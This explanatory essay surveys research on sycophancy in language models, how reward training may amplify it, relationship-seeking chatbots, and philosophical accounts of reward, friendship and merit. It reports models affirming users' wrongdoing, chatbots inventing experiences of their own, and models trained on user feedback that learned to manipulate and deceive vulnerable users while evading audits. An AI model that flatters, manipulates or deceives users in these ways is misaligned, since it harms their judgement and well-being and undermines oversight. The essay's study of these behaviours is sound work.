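Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people, using 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

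For the harmful acts, which included lying about having sent documents, the models endorsed the user in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear side. The median model took a clear side in only 1,432 of the 6,560 cases, so the figure doesn't mean that models endorsed nearly half of all the acts. The tests date from 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

The forum's verdict is itself a proxy for merit and may reflect one community's norms, although Cheng and colleagues found similar results using crowdworkers' judgments instead.

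An earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures a wider range of behaviour. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, based it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They compared eight models' answers with people's answers to open-ended requests for advice.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
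| Hedges or suggests instead of advising directly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests ways of coping but not of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

In one example, someone who has had several bad falls on a longboard and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A model offers strategies, while a person replies that the fear is normal and useful. The model's answer supports the user's plan but doesn't address whether it is a good one.

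A later version of ELEPHANT includes a test that depends less on outside judges. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each person's point of view. According to *When the market asks no price*, models affirmed both sides in 48 percent of cases. Sometimes neither person has done anything wrong, but a model that sides with whoever is asking isn't responding to what makes an action right. Such approval fails the third condition for merited admiration as well as the first, because it doesn't depend on merit.

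The other measures are harder to interpret because reassurance can be merited, for example when someone is anxious about an unanswered message. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. It tested cold replies designed to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures of reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. These replies passed the sycophancy tests in both benchmarks, but most failed a *FIGS* test of whether a reply validates the user to an appropriate degree. Training a model to lower its ELEPHANT score could therefore remove sympathy that users deserve.

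Scores can also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts to compare answers from chat interfaces with answers from the programming interfaces that researchers often use. Because the answers differ, a benchmark score may not describe what ordinary users see.

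### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged their side wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

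People who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined conflicts and 25 percent in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of the affirmed group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

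Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live study they were also 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it, but didn't significantly change its effect on their judgment. Many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or honest. Smith's poet wants applause as evidence that a poem is good. These participants may likewise have treated affirmation as evidence, although the chatbot would have affirmed them whatever they had done.

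The comparison had no neutral version of the chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the effects of criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the live study, nobody had established who was right in the participants' real conflicts, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The imagined conflicts are better evidence about unmerited approval.

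The experiments show that people's ratings would favour sycophancy, even when other people judged the approval undeserved. But the researchers set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so the experiments don't show that reward training causes sycophancy.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identified when training on a learned reward makes sycophancy more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They considered requests that reveal a user's false belief and sorted the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

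With the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Agreement becomes more common exactly when e^(r/β) is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. Training raises the rate to 54 percent if β is 1 and to 76 percent if β is 0.5. If agreement scores 1 point less, the rate falls to 14 percent if β is 1 and to 5 percent if β is 0.5. A model that rarely agrees at the start changes less. If it agrees 1 percent of the time and agreement scores 1 point more, the rate reaches only 7 percent even when β is 0.5.

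Training can make agreement more common even when the reward slightly favours corrections on average. Suppose corrections all score the same, nine in ten agreeing answers would beat a correction in 60 percent of comparisons, and the tenth would win only 1 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers then score about 0.09 less than corrections on average. A very large penalty on divergence would keep agreement near 30 percent or slightly below. But if β is 1, agreement rises to 37 percent, because training removes the terrible agreeing answers and makes the pleasing ones more common.

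Shapira and colleagues then measured how public reward models score the two kinds of answer. For each request, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of requests. As *n* increased, best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common for these requests and less common for the others. This is direct evidence that optimizing a learned reward can increase unmerited approval, and that it can reduce such approval when the reward favours accuracy.

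They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief may think an answer that confirms it is correct, whereas an independent rater may not share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are an especially risky source of reward, because they come from the people who asked the questions.

Developers could penalize answers that agree with a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 30 percent. But the training system would have to detect both that an answer agrees with a belief and that the belief is false. For the same reason, a reward function for merited admiration needs merit as an input.

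Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause. They tested three families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of training. A base model first learns to predict text. *Instruction tuning* then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training comes afterwards. On their version of ELEPHANT, the average rates were:

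| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The largest increase came before the models had any preference training. Across this and two other benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one case a later stage had a larger effect, with OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rising from 81.8 to 93.5 percent during training on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward didn't come from human approval.

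The two papers answer different questions, so both may be right. Shapira and colleagues explain which way a given reward pushes a model's behaviour, while Yang and colleagues measure how much of the final behaviour appears at each stage of training. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, the answers raters preferred were on average more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. They measured this using a pattern of activity inside the models that they had linked to sycophancy. But instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

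Reward may also contribute to sycophancy indirectly. More capable models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the examples for instruction tuning, so a small model could learn sycophancy by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues couldn't test this because developers of the more capable models don't publish their full training recipes.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

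In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the case of friendship. They made five versions of an open model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, disclosed things about themselves and claimed to have had their own experiences. To create the versions, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a pattern they had trained to increase this behaviour.

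They assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later. Participants rated the chatbots on scales from 0 to 100. At the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Averaged over the month, helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two types.

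Attachment changed differently over the month. Relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased. Participants also felt 10 points more understood by these chatbots, although that feeling declined. A moderately warm version had the greatest effects on attachment, while the warmest version put some people off.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

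Several signs of friendship appeared without the corresponding conditions. A chatbot that invents experiences of its own isn't being honest about itself. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions thought the chatbot's answers were more tailored to them, by 13 points, than people who talked to other versions did, even when the chatbot had no access to their earlier conversations. Their impression of a shared past was therefore partly false. The researchers produced the warmth by changing a number, so the study gives no evidence that goodwill was behind it.

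For the same reason, the study doesn't show that reward training produces relationship-seeking behaviour. It does suggest that ratings from one conversation would overstate how much people will enjoy such behaviour later. A reward model trained on first-session engagement ratings would learn from an 11-point advantage for this behaviour. The advantage would shrink to 4 points with ratings from the twentieth session, and to almost nothing with helpfulness ratings. The reward can therefore depend heavily on what people are asked and when.

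*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk et al., 2025) explains why the timing is more than a measurement problem. Alignment research usually assumes that people's goals are fixed before they use the system, but in a relationship, the system can change both what users want and how they judge its answers. The paper uses *socioaffective alignment* to mean trying to align AI with people's goals while accounting for this influence.

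It uses the term *social reward hacking* for a system's use of social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer conversations, while harming the user's long-term well-being. For example, a chatbot could get more reward by expressing sadness whenever a user tries to leave. Kirk's experiment found that exposure can change what people want. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants were 6 points more interested in future AI companionship and placed their chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. A system that then judged its success by these altered desires would have the same problem as the earlier example of the machine that makes Ana prefer solitude.

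### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a more direct test by training models on feedback from simulated users, which avoided exposing real people to the results. In the settings they studied, training for positive feedback reliably produced manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

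In this study, training on positive feedback caused the chatbot to do what won users' approval even when this harmed them. The feedback suggested that the chatbot had helped, but its behaviour lacked the first condition of friendship, concern for the other person's good. The study showed this only with simulated users, whose weaknesses the researchers had designed. Real users may resist more, or have weaknesses that the simulation lacked.

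Such behaviour would be easy to miss. If 2 percent of conversations involve vulnerable users, an audit of 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. An audit of 200 would almost certainly include at least one, but the auditors would still have to recognise what was wrong with it. Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and filtering out harmful examples with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

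### Companionship and loneliness

Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each session, and on most days it ended significantly lower than in a control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the improvement. The main analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which could exaggerate the benefit if those who found the chatbot unhelpful were more likely to drop out.

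Longer studies have been less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games, and found no significant overall effect on their social health after three weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger experiment, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks, or about 11 per person each day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

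Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and spend less time with other people. This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the topics of conversation, but not the amount of use, and there was no group without a chatbot. The experiment also didn't test reward training, because it compared ways of using a chatbot rather than ways of training one. Frequent contact is a sign of friendship, but the heaviest users tended to spend less time with people who could return their goodwill.

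*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on social chatbots, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test, not as established harms to the population. That caution seems right for the claim that companion apps leave most users lonelier, which these experiments don't establish.

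If a chatbot relieves loneliness, that is a benefit even if the chatbot isn't a friend. Loneliness is painful, and freedom from pain is the usual candidate for a simple value. A reward based on how lonely people feel might therefore capture the relief fairly well, provided that people report their feelings honestly and the relief lasts. But it would give the same score to someone who has a friend and someone who only believes they do, if both felt equally connected.

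### Could a chatbot be a friend?

The philosopher John Danaher argues that a machine could be a friend in the full sense. In "The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship" (2019), he accepts demanding conditions for friendship drawn from Aristotle, including mutual goodwill, honesty and some degree of equality. Ana can't inspect her friend Ben's mind, so she judges whether he meets these conditions by what he says and does over a long period. If that is enough evidence of Ben's friendship, Danaher thinks it should also be enough for a robot that behaves the same way.

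Under this argument, a machine must do more than hold one pleasant conversation. Ben's behaviour includes how he acts when Ana is ill, poor or dull company, and a robot would have to be equally reliable. A chatbot that became cold when a user stopped paying would fail both Danaher's test and the condition that goodwill should survive when a friendship becomes less rewarding. Users have seldom been able to test this, since companies can change or withdraw a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the relationship.

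Critics reply that the argument confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. Sven Nyholm makes an objection of this kind in *Humans and Robots* (2020). Ana treats Ben's visits as evidence that he cares about her, but she values the caring itself. If she found out that he had been acting, she would say that the visits had never been friendship. Danaher can answer that she would have learned this from further behaviour, such as a confession. That explains how she found out, but it doesn't show that caring consists only of behaviour.

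Alexis Elder compares sociable robots to counterfeit money, developing Aristotle's remark that a person who fakes friendship does something worse than counterfeiting. A forged coin may buy as much as a real one if nobody notices, but its owner still lacks what they think they have. The comparison is strongest when a company encourages users to believe that a chatbot cares about them. It is weaker for someone who knows that the chatbot may have no feelings and enjoys talking to it anyway, because that person isn't mistaken about what they have.

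Training raises another difficulty for Danaher's standard. Kind behaviour is evidence of goodwill only if it is more likely when goodwill is present than when it is absent. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ben cares about her. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he would keep visiting her through a long illness if he cared, and a 10 percent chance if he didn't. If he does keep visiting, she should be 89 percent sure that he cares. But if training would make a chatbot send supportive messages 95 percent of the time whether or not it had anything like goodwill, the messages shouldn't change her estimate of whether it does.

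The calculation shows only that we can't tell from this behaviour whether a chatbot has goodwill. Danaher could also point out that Ben's parents and friends rewarded him for being kind long before he met Ana, and few people would conclude from this that his kindness is fake.

Danaher claims, more modestly, that machines could provide Aristotle's lesser kinds of friendship, those based on usefulness or pleasure, and that these could support friendships between people. Many users find chatbots useful and pleasant. But if Aristotle's point about wine applies to chatbots, even a lesser friendship may need someone to be friends with.

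## Do people acquire such values from reward, and could machines?

Ben may have learned his kindness partly from rewards, and other people may learn such values the same way. Babies want food, warmth and relief from pain. Most grow up to care about their friends, and many come to want admiration only if they deserve it. If simple rewards can produce these values in a child, perhaps they can produce them in a machine, even if nobody can write a reward function that expresses them.

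The argument has three steps:

1. The rewards that people respond to from birth are simple.
2. By learning from these rewards, people come to value friendship and deserved esteem for their own sake.
3. A machine that learned from simple rewards could do the same.

If the argument works, developers may need only a reward that leads a system to care about the right things, as parents' praise sometimes does with children. The reward would not have to be high exactly when the value is present. Whether people are an example of this depends on what counts as reward in a person.

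### What is reward in a person?

According to de Font-Reaulx, theorists want human reward to meet two requirements. It should be a simple, innate signal that updates people's estimates of value, as the cheese does for the mouse. It should also be what people are ultimately trying to get. It is hard to find one thing that meets both requirements, a difficulty he calls the puzzle of reward.

*Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals from things such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. On this view, everything else, including a $20 bill, has value only because it predicts these signals. De Font-Reaulx objects that this makes love and science mere means to food, sex and safety. If nativism is right, step 2 of the argument is false, because nobody would value friendship for its own sake.

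Nativism also implies that affection should fade when the innate rewards stop. Suppose Ana's evenings with Ben used to include a dinner that gave her a reward of 1, and after each evening she corrects 10 percent of the error in her estimate of an evening's value. If the dinners stop and nothing replaces them, her estimate falls from 1 to about 0.35 after ten evenings and below 0.01 after 44. Aristotle's friendships of usefulness end like this, but other friendships survive. A nativist can reply that company is itself an innate reward. Ana would then have a reason to keep seeing Ben, but no reason to prefer him to anyone else whose company was equally rewarding.

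The other objection is that people don't always want *wireheading*, which means producing a reward signal directly instead of doing what normally causes it. They regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can sometimes resist it after reflection, and many refuse Nozick's experience machine. Yet if people were after the signal itself, the best possible life would be pressing a button that triggers it.

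The *goal-based view*, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, identifies reward with reaching goals that people have acquired, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, seeing one's children flourish or doing the right thing. This view fits step 2 well, since friendship can be one of the goals. But it has trouble explaining where the goals come from. If people learn them, the doubt that Petersen discussed about machines applies to people too, because the goals were supposed to provide the standard for learning. Proving a conjecture and tasting sugar also seem to play very different roles in the mind, so treating both as the same kind of reward is odd.

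Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no agent can learn its own reward function. An agent rewarded for cheese but not grapes may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. Adding a higher-level reward function to select the lower one doesn't solve the problem, because the higher-level function is then fixed.

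Sripada thinks the reward function corresponds to a Bayesian's standard of accuracy, which evidence doesn't change. On this view, it is a mistake to compare innate rewards to the Bayesian's initial beliefs, which enough evidence can correct.

Sripada uses these points to question whether such agents are morally responsible for what they do, but he also describes a process that could answer the regress objection. People may have an innate basis for *attachment*, such as a liking for camaraderie and athletic displays. A child who watches football with his father and friends becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, and the team itself then becomes a new source of reward signals without the child needing a new standard to acquire it.

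Ana could become attached to Ben in the same way. Her innate reward function wouldn't need to refer to him, and once she was attached, someone equally amusing might not be a substitute. This partly answers Stocker's worry that people who aim at friendship treat their friends as replaceable. But people can also become attached to a con man or a chatbot, so attachment doesn't ensure that anyone returns their goodwill.

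### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution to the puzzle, *evidentialism*, is that the mind tries to maximize a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and uses reward signals as evidence about it. He compares this to sight. The brain uses signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

This explains why a person might refuse to wirehead. A signal that comes from pressing a button is misleading evidence of value, and people can discount it as they would an optical illusion once they know its cause. People can also revise their estimates without a new signal. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less. Similarly, a scientist who discovers that a colleague invented the data behind her prize may stop valuing the prize before anyone takes it back.

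In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value u(s, a, s′) of taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s′*. The mind assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and updates them as signals arrive. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the reward signal is also the target.

Such a mind could learn that one value depends on another. Suppose Ana's mind gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that pleasant company has basic value, and that it has basic value only when the other person means well. A pleasant evening with a flatterer fits both. Then she learns that he mocks her behind her back, and she feels awful about the evenings she enjoyed. If this feeling has a probability of 0.8 under the second hypothesis and 0.2 under the first, the probability of the second rises from 50 to 80 percent. This works only because her feelings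 respond to what she learns about his motives.

The main objection is that basic value sounds mysterious. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is a quantity defined by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximize holiness and whose behaviour we can explain even if nothing is holy. This definition makes basic value less mysterious, but it also means that evidentialism doesn't guarantee that merit matters. If applause had basic value for someone whether or not they deserved it, wanting undeserved applause wouldn't be a mistake by evidentialism's standard.

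De Font-Reaulx also denies that anything has final or instrumental value "full stop", because every motive aims at basic value. Although this seems to conflict with step 2, a friendship needn't be a means to something else, because the function u can assign basic value directly to being friends. Similarly, Railton points out that friends are part of a friendship, not a way of producing it.

De Font-Reaulx also shows that the mind doesn't need Bayesian calculations to learn basic value. If it stores a separate estimate for each state, the mouse's simple learning rule can reach the correct values, provided that the signal *o* is right on average for each step:

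E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

This condition is sufficient, but de Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that it is necessary. Random errors are harmless in the long run. If dinner with Ben is worth 1 but feels like 0 half the time and 2 the rest, the average is still 1. Systematic errors don't average out. In de Font-Reaulx's example, healthy eating has basic value but the signal tracks sugar, so learning doesn't converge on the right values. If a doughnut is worth −1 but always feels like +1, eating more of them won't correct the estimate.

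Praise can mislead in the same way. Suppose praise for a discovery is worth 1, praise for a fraud is worth −1, and both feel like 1. The signal is wrong by 2 every time a fraud receives praise. The simple rule can learn the difference only if the signal already differs, on average, between deserved and undeserved praise. People might correct the error by reflection, as with the calorie label, but they would first have to know that fraud makes praise worthless. Evidentialism therefore explains how people could learn about merit from rewards only if those rewards already depend on merit.

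### Values in the way people divide up the world

People can't correct their view of undeserved praise unless they distinguish it from deserved praise. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that such distinctions are themselves part of what people value. In reinforcement learning, these distinctions make up the *state space*, the set of situations and options that an agent treats as different.

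Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sees nothing wrong with mixing meat and dairy. But when she plans a meal, she still asks herself which of the two to have, and she may choose a different dinner than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life.

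Another explanation is that these distinctions only reflect values that lie elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot whose designer first fixes the reward and then chooses the most useful way to represent the world. The designer can score a representation *c* by

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U is the expected utility of the plan π_c made with that representation and C is the cost of computing with it. A robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their height, while one that only walks through can use a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's task from its map, but the reward came first.

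Aronowitz argues that in people the distinctions also come from culture, language and old habits. She cites an experiment in which people watched a video and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. This suggests that language affects how people divide up events, but not that the divisions contain values. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that tests whether former values persist as they do in Masha's case.

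Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always chooses the option that seems best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing, although he knows a visible coating matters more to birds. Aronowitz thinks his habits of attention show that he is ambivalent, whereas the usual view is that he values birds fully but plans badly. Zaid starts out indifferent to birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. She argues that this gives him a reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will agree.

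Zaid's case raises a doubt about step 2, because his values may change without any reward for helping birds. Children who hear adults ask "Did she do it herself?" may similarly learn to distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. If so, people may acquire some of their complex values more through language and imitation than through reward.

### Would a highly rewarding life be a good one?

If innate rewards naturally led to complex values, a life that scored highly on them should contain things like friendship and achievement. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether it would. He asks which of the many ways people value things an AI should learn and promote. One candidate is the human reward function, which he tests by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

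Butlin defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat things as having value for the purposes of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive reward, and injury and illness have negative reward. Ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships aren't rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them. He compares a high-reward life with a list of goods that philosophers often defend, including pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, and excellence in work and play.

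One reason for optimism is that a high-reward life would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if high social reward requires them, real friendships and family relationships. Knowledge and achievement seem more likely to be missing, though such a life might include knowledge and developed abilities if learning is itself rewarding. Psychologists argue that people are also motivated to learn, explore and play without external reward, and some researchers explain this partly by treating progress in learning as rewarding.

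Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- The brain produces its own reward signals from what it perceives, so brain stimulation might produce a "high-reward" life with none of the other goods.
- Researchers don't know how pleasure is related to reward. If pleasure is reward, a pleasant life in something like the experience machine would score highly.
- People may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice.

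The case for friendship depends on Butlin's assumption that only real relationships provide high social reward. The chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives mixed evidence on this, because the imitation relationship seemed rewarding at first but less so after a month. The assumption may therefore be more accurate over years than over one conversation.

### Keeping a caregiver's values

Parents and teachers aren't always there to reward good behaviour, so a child needs some way to keep acting well without them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a simple model of how this could happen. A learner moves around a grid of 25 squares. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from the learner's reward, and a simulated caregiver adds 0.4 when the learner reaches a green square. A four-step route to a green square earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is present.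 Once the caregiver has gone, the same route earns −0.18, so the learner does better by standing still.

An ordinary reinforcement learner behaved accordingly. It learned to reach the square over 6,000 episodes with the caregiver and quickly stopped doing so when the caregiver left. Another learner also trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used the predictions as its own reward when it was alone. Its total reward was

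U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the predicted reward, and P is 1 if the caregiver is present and 0 if not. This learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped the learner adapt. After training in grids with one obstacle, it practised alone for another 6,000 episodes in grids with five. It did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning, and not significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's rewards.

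The method failed with too little data. Each doubling of the number of rewards the network had seen generally cut its prediction error about tenfold. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's internal reward rose while it reached the square less often, and it learned to move in loops. They compare the internal reward to the reward models that developers train on human ratings, and these loops are a small case of over-optimization. They also suggest that a learner is ready to be alone when one more social reward would no longer be worth giving.

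The experiment closest to friendship added another player, who couldn't reach a green square until the learner moved a boulder. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other player reached the square. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. The learner with an internal reward kept helping in new grids, while the ordinary learner stopped.

The learner's internal reward therefore depended on what happened to the other player, whether or not anyone was watching. That resembles goodwill in some respects, but reaching the square was never bad for the other player, so the experiment can't show whether the learner cared about that player's good or only about the square. No value in the grid depended on another value, and everything relevant was visible.

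Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise their learner as soon as it moved the boulder. The learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal. To avoid this, it would have to work out why the caregiver approved, which children can often do.

### An innate reward for approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a future AI might work like the brain, thinks people have an innate *approval reward* that makes such learning easier. People feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. As he explains in *Reward Function Design*, they can also get a weaker form just by imagining the other person's reaction. He equates this weaker form with pride, and guesses that some people turn their attention to it 10,000 times a day.

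Most reward functions in AI depend only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. Byrnes argues that the brain's reward function also responds to thoughts. For example, believing that a spider is nearby feels bad, even when the spider is out of sight. If only the sight of it felt bad, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. Similarly, someone who realizes that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment can feel pleased, although nothing new has happened.

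Approval reward could help explain Smith's observation that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised. A scientist who imagines what her friends would think if they knew everything will feel bad about faking data, even if nobody could ever find out. But she could also imagine the people she has fooled and enjoy their applause. Byrnes's proposal allows for both, so it does not by itself explain why many people care more about the informed audience.

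The audience's standards matter too. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Someone whose friends admired successful fraud might therefore feel proud of committing fraud. An approval reward can lead people to care about approval that nobody gives. This brings them closer to caring about merit, but whether they come to care about it depends on whom they admire and why.

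If Byrnes is right, step 1 is misleading, because people's innate rewards already respond to their thoughts about other minds. Ordinary AI training lacks such rewards. In that training, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects capable agents to learn to avoid only getting caught. Current language models may have picked up something like approval reward by imitating human writing, but researchers disagree about how well it would last in more capable systems. The proposal is also speculative, and Byrnes acknowledges that some of the groups of brain cells it relies on haven't been found.

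### Does a trained machine want its reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained with reward usually won't make reward their main aim. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste produces a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and "The pizza shop is nearby". Because these thoughts are about friends and pizza, the person comes to care more about those things, and not mainly about reward.

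In the same way, Turner expects that a robot rewarded for putting away trash will come to want the trash put away. If it later discovers the button that delivers its reward, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care less about trash, so it has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks this is also why people usually don't wirehead. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would produce a high reward. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant.

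If Turner is right, a reward function can produce an agent that values friendship even if the function doesn't express that value. But it is then also hard to predict which values training will produce because, as Turner points out, training for reward favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally.

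Suppose a chatbot starts with two equally strong motives, to praise good work and to praise whatever the user is proud of. Each reward makes any motive that led to the answer 10 percent stronger. In 95 of every 100 conversations, both motives lead to the same rewarded answer, so both grow equally. In the other five, only praising what the user is proud of earns a reward. After 100 conversations, that motive is 1.6 times as strong as the other, and after 1,000 it is about 117 times as strong. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how small differences in reward could build up even in a system that never thinks about reward.

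Human evolution illustrates the same problem. Turner notes that natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but people don't generally aim at it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that it is often efficient for people to value something for its own sake because earlier generations found it useful, even if it later becomes less useful. People may have come to value friendship for its own sake partly in this way. Marklund and colleagues treat the same confusion of means with ends as a source of misalignment in machines. The human case therefore suggests that training can produce complex values, but it gives little reason to think that a trainer could choose which ones.

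Turner's essay covers only *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The writer Gwern replied that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero, for instance, is rewarded for winning and searches for moves that it predicts will win. People also plan ahead, at least for important decisions, so it isn't clear that Turner's account of the pizza covers all of human motivation. The dispute between Turner and Gwern prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments to settle it.

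Turner has since withdrawn his argument that training couldn't strengthen thoughts about reward because agents would have no concept of reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

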